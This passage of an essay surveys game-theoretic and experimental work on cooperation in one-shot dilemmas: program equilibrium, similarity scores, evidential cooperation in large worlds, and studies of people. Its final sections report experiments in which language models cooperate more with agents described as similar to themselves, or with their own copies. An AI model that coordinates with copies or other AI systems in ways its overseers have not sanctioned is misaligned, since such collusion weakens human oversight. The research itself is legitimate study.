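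A more trusting program does not necessarily do better. Critch and colleagues show that when k is large, two programs defect against each other if each is written to cooperate unless it can prove that the other will defect. The argument is the same as before with the moves swapped, since a proof that they will defect makes them defect.

They left open what happens when the trusting program meets the cautious one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this with a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and each valid proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. The cautious program cannot be exploited, so it must defect, which gives it 3 and the trusting program 0.

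### When defecting no longer dominates

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would get it 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which needs a second proof before it cooperates: that the other program would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test. (Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of it with the example of someone who has a cold. The virus in effect cooperates by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.)

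The table shows what the author of each row's program gets against each column's program.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the original game, defecting was better whatever the stranger did. Here DefectBot never does better than PrudentBot, and it does worse against FairBot and PrudentBot. But PrudentBot isn't always the best choice, since only CliqueBot gets 2 against CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code, so no program is best against all others.

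### Running the other program instead

A program can prove what another program will do only if it can reason about that program. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both programs did this, they would run each other forever.

Oesterheld proposed a way around this in 2019. His program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. The chain ends when a program cooperates unconditionally, which takes 100 programs on average, and every program before it then copies that move. If the player submitted DefectBot instead, the stranger's program would cooperate only 1% of the time, and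 she would get 1.02 on average rather than 2.

This program is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with a defector one time in a hundred, but it works even when nobody understands the other program.

### Seeing only a measure of similarity

People rarely see each other's full decision procedures, but they may learn something about how alike they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study players who each submit a policy whose only input is a number measuring how different the two policies are.

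In their simplest example, each player picks a threshold, and her policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than her threshold. That number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each policy and uniformly from 0 to 1. If both players pick a threshold of 1, both always cooperate.

Suppose the player lowers her threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.25. Her policy cooperates only when the noise is below 0.5, which is half the time, while the stranger's cooperates when the noise is below 0.75, which is three quarters of the time. With the standard payoffs, she gains 0.5 by cooperating less and loses 0.5 because he does too, so she still gets 2 and is indifferent between the two thresholds. If his cooperation gave her 3 instead of 2, the same change would lower her payoff from 3 to 2.75.

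The kind of noise matters more than the amount. Doubling the noise makes no difference if both players double their thresholds. But if the noise has no upper limit, the players can't both always cooperate in equilibrium. With normally distributed noise and the standard payoffs, they can cooperate at most half the time.

The paper's main theorem covers two-player games in general. If a pair of strategies gives each player at least the payoff that the other can't prevent her from getting, which is 1 in the standard table, then some measure of difference makes that pair an equilibrium. A measure with only two possible values is enough. So a single number can support every cooperative outcome that reading the full code can, provided the measure is suitably chosen.

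The theorem also allows unequal outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two thirds of the time. A second theorem covers symmetric games where the effects of the two players' moves add, as in the standard table. It requires a measure that treats the players alike and rates a policy's copy as at least as similar to it as any other policy. Each player must also be able to look as different as possible from the other whichever move she makes, so that a high difference score reveals nothing about her move. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other. If their payoffs differed, the player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

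Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In their more complicated dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. The networks took turns adjusting to improve their own payoffs against each other. From random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. This is unsurprising, because a network gains nothing by cooperating with another that ignores how similar the two are.

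In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but soon cooperated less when they trained against each other. In the end, 26 of the runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. So players can find these equilibria by learning, but in these experiments they needed the initial training to do so.

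### Similarity that doesn't depend on her choice

The threshold example works because the player can't defect more often without making her policy look different. Duclaux and colleagues consider games in which each player can always replace her program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player. They prove that if neither program randomises, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

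This explains why many facts about a stranger can't replace a check. If the player learns that she and the stranger grew up in the same town, her g may rise. But if she defects, she will still have grown up there, and the stranger will see no difference. An EDT player may treat the similarity as a reason to cooperate, but it protects neither of them if the other defects.

More cautious players need a check that reveals more. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs that received only a blurred signal of which program they faced, in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. When the programs required an 80% chance of facing one they would cooperate with, no equilibrium was fully cooperative if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it.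 The threshold was 14% for programs that required only a 50% chance, while programs that required certainty needed a perfect signal. These figures are for one kind of signal and these eight programs, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for people.

### Intentions that leak

People can sometimes tell from a face or a voice what someone is about to do. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) models a player who intends to cooperate. She thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other player would notice with probability α and defect too. If he didn't notice, he would cooperate with probability β. Here α is not the chance that he runs her procedure.

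If cooperating costs her c and his cooperation gives her b, she expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting. She should therefore cooperate when

αβ > c/b.

In the standard payoff table, cooperating is her better choice only if αβ exceeds one half, where α is the probability she gives to his cooperating and β is the chance that he would notice if she switched to defecting. If she thinks he has an 80% chance of cooperating, the chance that he would notice must be above 62.5%.

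The left-hand side replaces g, but here her decision to defect would *cause* him to defect, so a CDT player can accept the calculation. His general willingness to cooperate also matters here, because noticing her switch can change his move only if he would otherwise have cooperated.

This works only if he notices before he chooses. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry beliefs from face-to-face life into anonymous experiments, where they arguably don't belong. They also cite research in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. A player facing a stranger who can't observe her should set α at about zero, in which case the calculation favors defecting.

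### What a causal decision theorist can accept

When a CDT player submits a program that the stranger's program will read, her choice affects his program's move. If he submits FairBot, she gets 2 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot. She can prefer FairBot on causal grounds, without accepting premise 5 or estimating how much his reasoning resembles hers.

This works only if the program he checks is the one that actually chooses her move. If she could secretly overrule her FairBot after his program had read it, she would defect and get 3. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes program equilibrium as allowing credible commitments, which players can't make in an ordinary one-shot game. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that the approach shifts the question from the program to its author. It explains why someone would submit FairBot, but not how an agent that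 is already running should reason about a similar agent.

Checking also removes most of the risk. An EDT player who cooperates without checking may get 0 even if her estimates are right, whereas FairBot and PrudentBot never get 0, however wrong their programmers are about the stranger.

This changes which players thrive in a population. When followers of the argument couldn't tell whom they had met, defectors gained from their cooperation and eventually took over. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with fully readable code, every population of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. (Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the answer went the other way, about 96% of populations would still get there.)

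Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas. They think people's ability to read one another only remotely resembles their programs' perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the programs may also need impractically long computations.

Even with perfect checking, the player has to guess which program the stranger will submit. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least what she can guarantee herself. A prior over strangers therefore still helps her choose a program. But if she submits PrudentBot and her prior is badly wrong, she still gets at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

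## Does a very large number of unseen players change the answer?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to cooperate with players so far away that we can never exchange signals with them or read their programs. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld combines the argument about similar players with the physics hypothesis that the universe is large enough to contain vast numbers of intelligent beings we can never observe or affect. In such a universe, some of these beings probably face choices like ours and think about them as we do, so one person's choice is evidence about the choices of a great many others.

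Oesterheld expects the argument to matter little between strangers on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. In one example, a player in a game like Hofstadter's is about to mail a card marked C, for cooperate. The postal worker, who has become almost perfect at predicting these games, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. This information screens off nearly all the correlation between her choice and theirs. She could not get such information about players beyond the observable universe.

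### How a tiny correlation adds up

In Oesterheld's version of the twenty-player game, each C adds $2 to every other player's winnings, and each D adds $5 to the player's own. If a player's choice has the same correlation g with each of the 19 others, cooperating gains her an expected 19 × $2 × g and costs her $5, so she does better by cooperating if g exceeds about 0.13. With a thousand other players, the threshold falls to 0.0025.

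The threshold falls because each cooperator helps everyone. A being in another part of the universe can do something an agent values even though it can't send her money, provided she cares about what happens where it lives. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and has little left to reduce nearby. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who also care about art, science and happy societies. A distant agent who cares about art has the opposite opportunity, because her world is full of interesting things and of suffering she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can treat her own help as evidence that the other will help too.

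Now suppose that a billion other agents share the first agent's values and a billion share the second's. An agent who cooperates gives up 1 by her own values and adds 2 to those of the other group. The first agent's choice shifts each agent's chance of cooperating by only 0.001. If she cooperates instead of defecting, she can expect these changes:

| Change | Worth to her |
|---|---|
| Her own act | −1 |
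| A million more cooperators who share her values | −1,000,000 |
| A million more cooperators with the other values | +2,000,000 |

Cooperating leaves her 999,999 better off. Against one stranger in the standard table, with a g of 0.001, it would have left her 0.998 worse off.

The middle row is easy to overlook. Agents who share her values also give something up when they cooperate, and she minds their loss as much as her own. Let N₁ be the number of agents who share her values and g₁ her correlation with each of them, and let N₂ and g₂ be the same for agents with the other values. When the numbers are large, her own act hardly counts, and she should cooperate if

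(N₂ × g₂) / (N₁ × g₁) > c/b.

The cost-benefit threshold applies again, but now to a ratio of correlations. Halving every g leaves the ratio unchanged. But if g₂ were 0.0004 while g₁ stayed at 0.001, she would expect to lose about 200,000 by cooperating.

Large numbers of players also make up for much of the correlation that experience removes. A player who began with a uniform prior and watched a hundred games had a g of about 0.01 left, which was far too little to make cooperation rational in the standard table. Oesterheld uses the same figure: if her cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators. It doesn't matter if 99.99% of agents are unconnected with her, because her choice makes no difference to what they do.

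Oesterheld compares the unseen players to a million balls in a box, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many that are, so he doesn't see cooperating as a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. The comparison is a fair answer to doubts about individual agents, but not to doubts that apply to all of them at once, such as whether a correlation without causation is a reason to act.

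Some of the correlations could also be negative, so that her cooperating made other agents more likely to defect. Oesterheld replies that if we learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, we would hardly lower our estimate of how many others do. Among n agents who each cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two agents can be as high as 1/4 but can't fall below −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large. A particular agent's choice could still tend to be the opposite of the others'.

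### Caring about some people more than others

The example divided agents into those who share her values and those who don't, but in a more general calculation she can care about each person to a different degree. Suppose that people all over the universe occasionally face a one-shot dilemma in which cooperating exposes a player to a 1% risk of death and spares the other player a 2% risk. For each person who might play, let g be the correlation between his choice and hers, and let k be the value she places on his survival compared with her own. For herself, g and k are both 1.

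If she cooperates, the share of players who cooperate rises by the average of g. Each extra cooperator spares someone a 2% risk. That person could be anyone, so the benefit to her is proportional to 2% × (average g) × (average k). Each extra cooperator also takes on a 1% risk, but these people are not a random sample, since they are more likely to be the ones correlated with her. The cost is therefore proportional to 1% × (average of g × k). She should cooperate when

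(average of g × k) / (average g × average k) < 2,

or, for other payoffs, when this ratio is below b/c. It equals 1 if how much she cares about people is unrelated to how strongly she is correlated with them. It is higher if she cares most about the people whose choices go with hers, because they bear the costs while others get most of the benefits.

Suppose that 1% of a very large population resemble her and have a g of 0.05, while everyone else has a g of 0.001.

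| Whom she cares about | Benefit must exceed this many times the cost |
|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1 |
| People who resemble her at 0.5, everyone else at 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Only people who resemble her | 34 |
| Only herself | 671 |

Someone who cares about everyone equally would cooperate even without any correlation. In the second row, where k is 0.1 and g is 0.001, the player would need a benefit almost ten times the cost to cooperate in a single game against someone who doesn't resemble her. Across the whole population, she needs only 2.3 times the cost, although she is no kinder and no more strongly correlated with anyone.

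The last row covers a purely selfish player. Her test is whether the average g exceeds c/b, the same condition as for meeting one randomly chosen stranger. The size of the universe no longer matters, because millions of extra cooperators don't help her unless one of them is her opponent. A player who also cares about the future of people very like herself does better, but the people she values are likely to be the same ones who lose c by cooperating.

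These figures assume that she treats all opponents alike. She could probably do better by favouring those with the kind of values that someone correlated with her might have had.

Her case for cooperating may be stronger if a stranger can predict her only roughly. Suppose he cooperates only if he expects her to, but all he can tell about her is that she overthinks things. If his expectations about overthinkers are accurate on average, her cooperating is evidence that people in his position will treat all overthinkers better. The same test then applies among overthinkers. It is easier to pass if overthinking is what made her values and choices resemble other people's, since everyone in this group overthinks.

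### What counts as the same choice?

In a payoff table, both players choose between acts labelled "cooperate" and "defect". Distant agents have different values, resources and options, so it is less clear what we can infer about one agent's act from another's.

Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that everyone should cooperate except people named Dennis. Dennis can't take his decision as evidence that others will adopt the same rule, because a player called Dana who reasoned the same way would exempt people named Dana, and both would defect. His choice is evidence about other players' choices only when it is described in a way that also fits them, such as "exempt people with my name."

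The problem is harder when three players have different tastes in cake. The first has one strawberry cake, worth 1 to her, and one vanilla cake, worth 2. The second has three vanilla cakes, each worth 1, but would value a strawberry cake at 4. The third has one strawberry cake and values either kind at 1. Keeping their own cakes gives them 3, 3 and 1. They could redistribute the cakes to get 5, 4 and 2, but infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. If the first player gives away her strawberry cake, she may expect something in return, but she can't work out how much from the players' similarity alone.

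Oesterheld proposes that all the correlated agents maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. An agent who gives extra weight to her own values will refuse to give up 1 so that someone else gains 1.01. If the others reason the same way, they will refuse too, and everyone misses a small gain. By the same reasoning, she should sometimes help agents who can never help her, because helping them is evidence that others will help her without getting anything back.

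The weights remain a problem, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by 100 leaves their preferences unchanged but gives them a hundred times the influence on the sum. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) agrees that agents must all maximise the same sum to secure every gain that would make someone better off and no one worse off. But Treutlein argues against setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities to the same spread, because some agents could then be worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

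### Bargaining with unknown partners

Treutlein instead treats ECL as a bargaining problem, even though the agents never talk. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Spending s units on Bob's values is worth √(2s) to him, so the first units help him most. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

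If each instead spends s units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, she gets 15 − 2s and he gets 2√(2s). Both gain for any s between 1.25 and 2.5, but Alice prefers a lower s and Bob a higher one. Treutlein suggests they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. Here s would be about 1.85, with Alice getting 11.3 and Bob 3.84. Distant reasoners might arrive at this solution independently because its axioms are simple, though this is a further assumption about how they think.

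The full model adds uncertainty about the other agents' *types*, meaning their values and options. When there are very many agents, cooperating benefits a type if the expected gains from other types' cooperation outweigh the expected losses from its own type's cooperation, each weighted by how common that type is thought to be. An agent who is certain that everyone shares her type expects no such gains, because there are no other types to trade with.

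Treutlein uses the Nash solution to work through two cases, each with two types. The value of resources grows with their square root in the first case and with their logarithm in the second, where each type has a billion units. The table gives the gain from cooperation as a percentage of what an agent could expect without it.

| Chance that another agent has the other type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
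|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, the gains shrink roughly with the square of the chance, because agents who think the other type is rare both do less for it and expect less from it. The gains shrink more slowly in the logarithmic case, where even a small share of another agent's resources is very valuable.

Treutlein also extends Spohn's dependency equilibria to this setting. An outcome is such an equilibrium if every type does at least as well as when all types act selfishly. As in the two-player game, this includes the outcome where everyone acts selfishly. If the players' choices are independent, only ordinary equilibria remain.

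Smaller groups may also prefer to cooperate among themselves. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each by acting selfishly. The first two can do a lot for everyone, while the third can do little for the others. The Nash solution gives the three agents 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by ignoring the third. An agent therefore has to guess which group her counterparts would choose, as well as what terms they would accept. The model also assumes that all agents share the same prior, which Treutlein considers important to relax.

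### Do her counterparts share her values?

The agents whose choices correlate with an agent's own may mostly want what she wants. As with a single stranger, accepting the same decision theory isn't enough to link two agents' choices. They must also have the same evidence and form beliefs in the same way. Agents who match in all these respects most likely have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, though they could have become alike independently. A common origin also shapes what agents value, so an agent's closest counterparts may have little to offer her in trade.

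The links may also be fragile. Whether Alice accepts an argument can depend on her mood or on who presents it, so her reasoning before lunch may not reliably predict even her own reasoning after lunch. She may still have counterparts with quite different values, but they would have come to reason like her by such particular routes that she can't predict what they want. If she guesses wrong, she gives something up for values that none of them hold. On this view, ECL is correct in theory, but someone who accepts it should usually act as she would have anyway.

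DiGiovanni (2025) also argues, in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. DiGiovanni applies this to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

I think the point about common origins weakens the case for cooperation more than the point about fragility does. Fragility lowers an agent's correlation with everyone, which hardly matters when there are billions of agents and only the ratio counts. A common origin changes the ratio by linking her more closely to agents who share her values. Suppose half of all agents have other values, and she thinks her choice is linked to the choices of 90% of those who share her values but only 10% of those who don't. Nine out of ten linked agents then share her values. In Treutlein's model, this has the same effect as a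 10% chance of meeting the other type, so the gain from cooperating falls from 41% to 0.6% in the square-root case and from 93% to 9% in the logarithmic one.

Oesterheld replies to a similar worry by arguing that a decision theory is compatible with almost any values, so two followers of EDT can want completely different things. Some linked agents therefore probably have other values, but we can't infer from this what share of them do. A better defence is that the benefits may be very large. In the example of the agent who can give up 1 to provide 100, cooperating is worthwhile even if she is fifty times as strongly correlated with agents who share her values as with those who don't, provided the two groups are equally large.

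That defence assumes she knows what the other agents value. If there is a one in ten chance that her help serves their values, a benefit of 100 becomes an expected benefit of 10. Oesterheld thinks that biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about what distant agents want, and recommends broadly useful acts such as promoting moral reflection and ordinary cooperation. This advice is sensible if her counterparts resemble evolved agents in general, but the argument from common origins gives a reason to doubt that they do.

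One reply to the problem of different options is that agents who face quite different concrete choices may all be able to adopt the same general policy. The choice to adopt a policy is probably more similar across agents than the choice to send someone a cake. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* suggests that an agent promote the values of others who practise ECL whenever she can do this more efficiently than she can promote her own. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests helping people whose decisions might correlate with ours. These policies could favour different beneficiaries, since an agent may practise ECL and still reason too differently from us for our decisions to correlate.

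### What a single meeting does not require

A player who meets one stranger needs a much stronger correlation than an agent who practises ECL, but she needs fewer assumptions about the world and her own values. ECL requires a universe with very many agents, and an infinite number would make total gains hard to compare. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain $1, their total gain is infinite, and it is no larger if each gains $2. Treutlein assumes a finite number and thinks a solution to this problem would plausibly leave the conclusions unchanged.

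The agent also has to care about what happens far away, and each additional good outcome there has to add value for her. Someone who wants as little suffering as possible gains every time another agent prevents some, but someone who only wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere gains nothing from a second proof. Her counterparts must also care about something she can provide where she is, so she can't help those who only want ice cream for themselves.

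Premise 5, that a correlation without causation is a reason to act, also has less support from other theories here. A CDT player who would commit herself before someone copied her has no reason to do so in this case, because distant agents already exist and she cannot affect them. FDT players can take into account agents who run their procedure, but the closest matches may also be the most likely to share their values.

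With enough agents, a player who is unsure which decision theory is right may have reason to cooperate even if she strongly doubts EDT. Under the hedging rule of MacAskill and colleagues, she should cooperate in the example with two billion agents as long as she thinks EDT has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the hedging rule, whatever they think of ECL.

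## Do people and language models behave as the argument predicts?

A player who follows the argument cooperates because her own choice is her best evidence about the stranger's. If she is told what he chose, she no longer needs that evidence, and she should defect whether he cooperated or defected. Many kind players would still cooperate if they knew the stranger had cooperated. An experimenter can therefore separate the two motives by sometimes revealing the stranger's choice first.

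### People who cooperate until they know

In *Thinking through Uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had students play a series of one-shot games for money against different opponents, including three versions of the same prisoner's dilemma.

| What the student knew | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 37% |

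Even if every student who cooperated in one of the first two versions also cooperated in the third, that would account for only 19 of the 37 points. So in at least 18% of cases, a student cooperated when she didn't know the opponent's choice but defected in both versions where she knew it. An EDT player with a large enough g would do this, but a CDT player never would. Kindness doesn't easily explain it either, since a kind student would have had the most reason to cooperate when she knew the opponent had cooperated.

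Shafir and Tversky called this behaviour quasi-magical thinking, the term Masel later borrowed. But the students who cooperated may simply not have thought the problem through. A student might defect against a cooperator to take advantage of him, and against a defector to protect herself. If she doesn't know which she faces, neither reason clearly applies, and she may not notice that she would defect in both cases. The three rates alone can't show whether students made this mistake or treated their own choice as evidence.

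### One choice at four different payoffs

Changing the payoffs might distinguish the two explanations, because a player who reasons from correlation should cooperate more readily when mutual cooperation pays more. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each make a single choice with an anonymous partner. Two defectors got $2 each, a lone defector got $7 and a lone cooperator got $1. Two cooperators got $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, depending on the session.

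After choosing, each player guessed what percentage of people in the room had cooperated, and earned $3 if the guess was within five percentage points. As a rough test of the argument, the last two columns of the table show what each act would be worth if r were the cooperators' average guess and s were the defectors' average guess.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cooperated | Cooperators' guess | Defectors' guess | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
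|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 47% | 28% | $1.94 | $3.40 |
| $4 | 34% | 59% | 35% | $2.78 | $3.74 |
| $5 | 51% | 65% | 30% | $3.59 | $3.52 |
| $6 | 60% | 68% | 43% | $4.39 | $4.14 |

By this calculation, cooperating is better only in the $5 and $6 games, which are also the two in which most people cooperated. We would expect this pattern if many players followed something like EDT.

The fit is suggestive, but the two guesses come from different people. The cooperators may have been optimists to begin with and cooperated because they expected others to. All 12 players who guessed that at least 90% would cooperate also cooperated, compared with 4% of those who guessed below 10%. Selfish causal reasoning doesn't predict this pattern, since a player gains at least $1 by defecting whether the partner cooperates or defects. The pattern is predicted both by a wish to repay kindness and by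 treating one's own choice as evidence of what others will choose.

Charness and colleagues also asked 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rates. If players had only treated their own choices as evidence about others, cooperators should have guessed higher than these onlookers and defectors lower. The onlookers guessed 46%, 53%, 56% and 63%, well above the defectors' guesses in every game but not reliably different from the cooperators'. Perhaps defectors adopted a pessimistic view of others to justify their own choice. The onlookers also guessed what other onlookers would say, and only 13 gave the same number as their own guess, which suggests that people don't simply assume everyone thinks as they do.

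Kindness would also lead to more cooperation in the $6 game. There, a cooperator gives up $1 to give her partner $5. In the $3 game, if her partner cooperates, she gives up $4 to give him only $2. Habits from repeated everyday dealings with the same people could have the same effect, because cooperation in such dealings is also easier to sustain when its benefits are larger. Confusion seems a weaker explanation. The experimenters went through every outcome aloud, and players with higher scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, cooperated slightly more, although they expected less cooperation from others.

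The results also give a reader of the experiment a reason not to cooperate. Cooperation in the $6 game requires g to exceed one fifth, and a uniform exchangeable prior puts g well above that. But someone who knows how 86 people played that game, and considers herself and her partner comparable to them, has a g of only 1/89, or about 0.01.

### Language models with no information about the other player

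Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are in some ways better subjects for this question than people, because an experimenter can control everything a model knows about its opponent, rerun it from the same starting point, and have it play against a copy of itself.

Without such information, recent models mostly defect, as textbooks recommend. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a set of experiments in which six models made more than 50,000 decisions across five games. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate, the models averaged 0.072. When the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs spread, the only model that sometimes cooperated died out, and the average fell to 0.021.

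The same models did far better when the experimenters changed the situation. They averaged 0.801 when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them, 0.695 when they could hand their choice to a mediator, and 0.587 when they played each other repeatedly. Reputation helped less. Showing a partner's recent games raised the average to 0.321, but adding the histories of that partner's own partners lowered it to 0.227, perhaps because the models had trouble using so much information. In each of these settings, a player's act can affect what others do or what she is paid, so a CDT player also has a reason to cooperate.

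Defection in the bare game doesn't show which decision theory a model follows. A CDT player defects there, but so does an EDT player who thinks her choice is only weak evidence about an unknown opponent's. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to give the model a reason to expect its choice to be correlated with its opponent's.

### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used the standard payoff table. They asked each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. The prompt defined similarity as the degree to which the two reasoned and reached conclusions in the same way when facing the same strategic problem. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model decided ten times at each value.

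| Model | What it did as the score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating, which they first did at scores between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, then fell back to never cooperating |
| GPT-5.4 mini | defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | mixed the two acts at every score, cooperating a little more as it rose |

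When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Adding a single sentence about similarity made six of the nine models switch from consistently defecting to consistently cooperating.

GPT-5.4 mini also accepted that an identical reasoner would choose as it did. At a score of 100%, it reasoned that defecting is dominant, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument in some runs. Binmore draws the same conclusion from symmetry, while the other six models drew Hofstadter's.

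The models' written reasoning gives some evidence that those that cooperated did not do so out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for the model's own payoff was common at every score. Superrational reasoning became steadily more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases, while the aim of raising the players' total payoff stayed rare. At higher scores, the models also described the other player less as an independent agent and more as one whose choice they could predict from their own.

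Such reasoning may not reveal what produced a choice. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, therefore suggest inferring motives from behaviour in situations designed so that different motives lead to different acts. For example, an agent that cares about its copies should help one even when their goals conflict, while an agent that helps copies only because they share its goals should stop. In one of their tests, a model picks which tasks it and another model will do for credits, knowing that the other model will never face the same choice. Any generosity must therefore come from something other than the correlation this argument relies on. They found that different models cooperated for substantially different reasons, and that small changes to the framing could greatly change a model's behaviour.

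### What does "80% similar" mean?

The researchers rewrote their prompt several times before settling on this wording. In an early version, they described the model only as X% similar to its opponent. Some models interpreted this as a general similarity in style or values, some as the probability that the two answers were correlated, and others as the probability that both answers came from the same distribution.

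Even in the final version, a model could interpret the score in two ways. It could read a score of 80% as an 80% chance that the other player chooses the same act, whichever act that is. Cooperating is then better only if the score exceeds 75%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated on this basis in one run. A model could also read the score as α from the copy mixture, the chance that the other player copies its reasoning, in which case the score only has to exceed 50%. Qwen read a score of 40% this way, valued cooperating at 0.8 and defecting at 1, and defected.

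With scores in steps of ten, a model that used the first reading would start cooperating at 80%, and one that used the second would start at 60%. The six models reached full cooperation in that range. So two models could apply the same decision theory to the same score and still choose differently because they used different readings of the score.

At 50%, where the second reading makes the two acts equally good, Kimi K2.6 chose differently from one run to the next. In one run it cooperated, because both acts had a higher expected payoff if the other player was likely to cooperate. In another it defected, because defecting had the better worst case and would still be a good choice if the score were slightly wrong.

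### A similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues use the second reading to define a solution concept. Suppose both players intend to make the same choice, and one considers switching. Let b be the probability that the other switches with her. (Here b is not the benefit of cooperation.) The shared choice is a *similarity equilibrium* if, given b, neither player expects to gain by switching.

If both players intend to defect in the standard table and one switches to cooperating, she gets 2 if the other follows, which has probability b, and 0 if he doesn't. Her expected payoff is 2b, which is more than the 1 she gets from mutual defection if b is more than one half. If both intend to cooperate and she switches to defecting, she gets 1 if he follows and 3 if he doesn't. Her expected payoff is then 3 − 2b, which is more than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation if b is less than one half.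 Mutual defection is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when b is below one half, and mutual cooperation is the only one when b is above it. When b is zero, a similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which all players do the same thing.

Spohn's dependency equilibria include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The new concept yields only one because it fixes b in advance and uses the same b whichever choice the players start from. It leaves out how two strangers would learn b. Kundu and colleagues offer it mainly as a description of how models behave, and doubt that it can settle how an ideal agent should decide, since a CDT player would reject it.

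The concept describes behaviour in two-player dilemmas fairly well. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. The threshold falls to 20% when mutual cooperation pays 5 and defecting alone pays 6, and to 10% when they pay 10 and 11. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. When Gemini could reason at greater length in the original game, it switched sharply at 50%, as the concept predicts.

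(The second version is also the $6 game from the experiment on people, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. There, 60% of people cooperated without any similarity score at all.)

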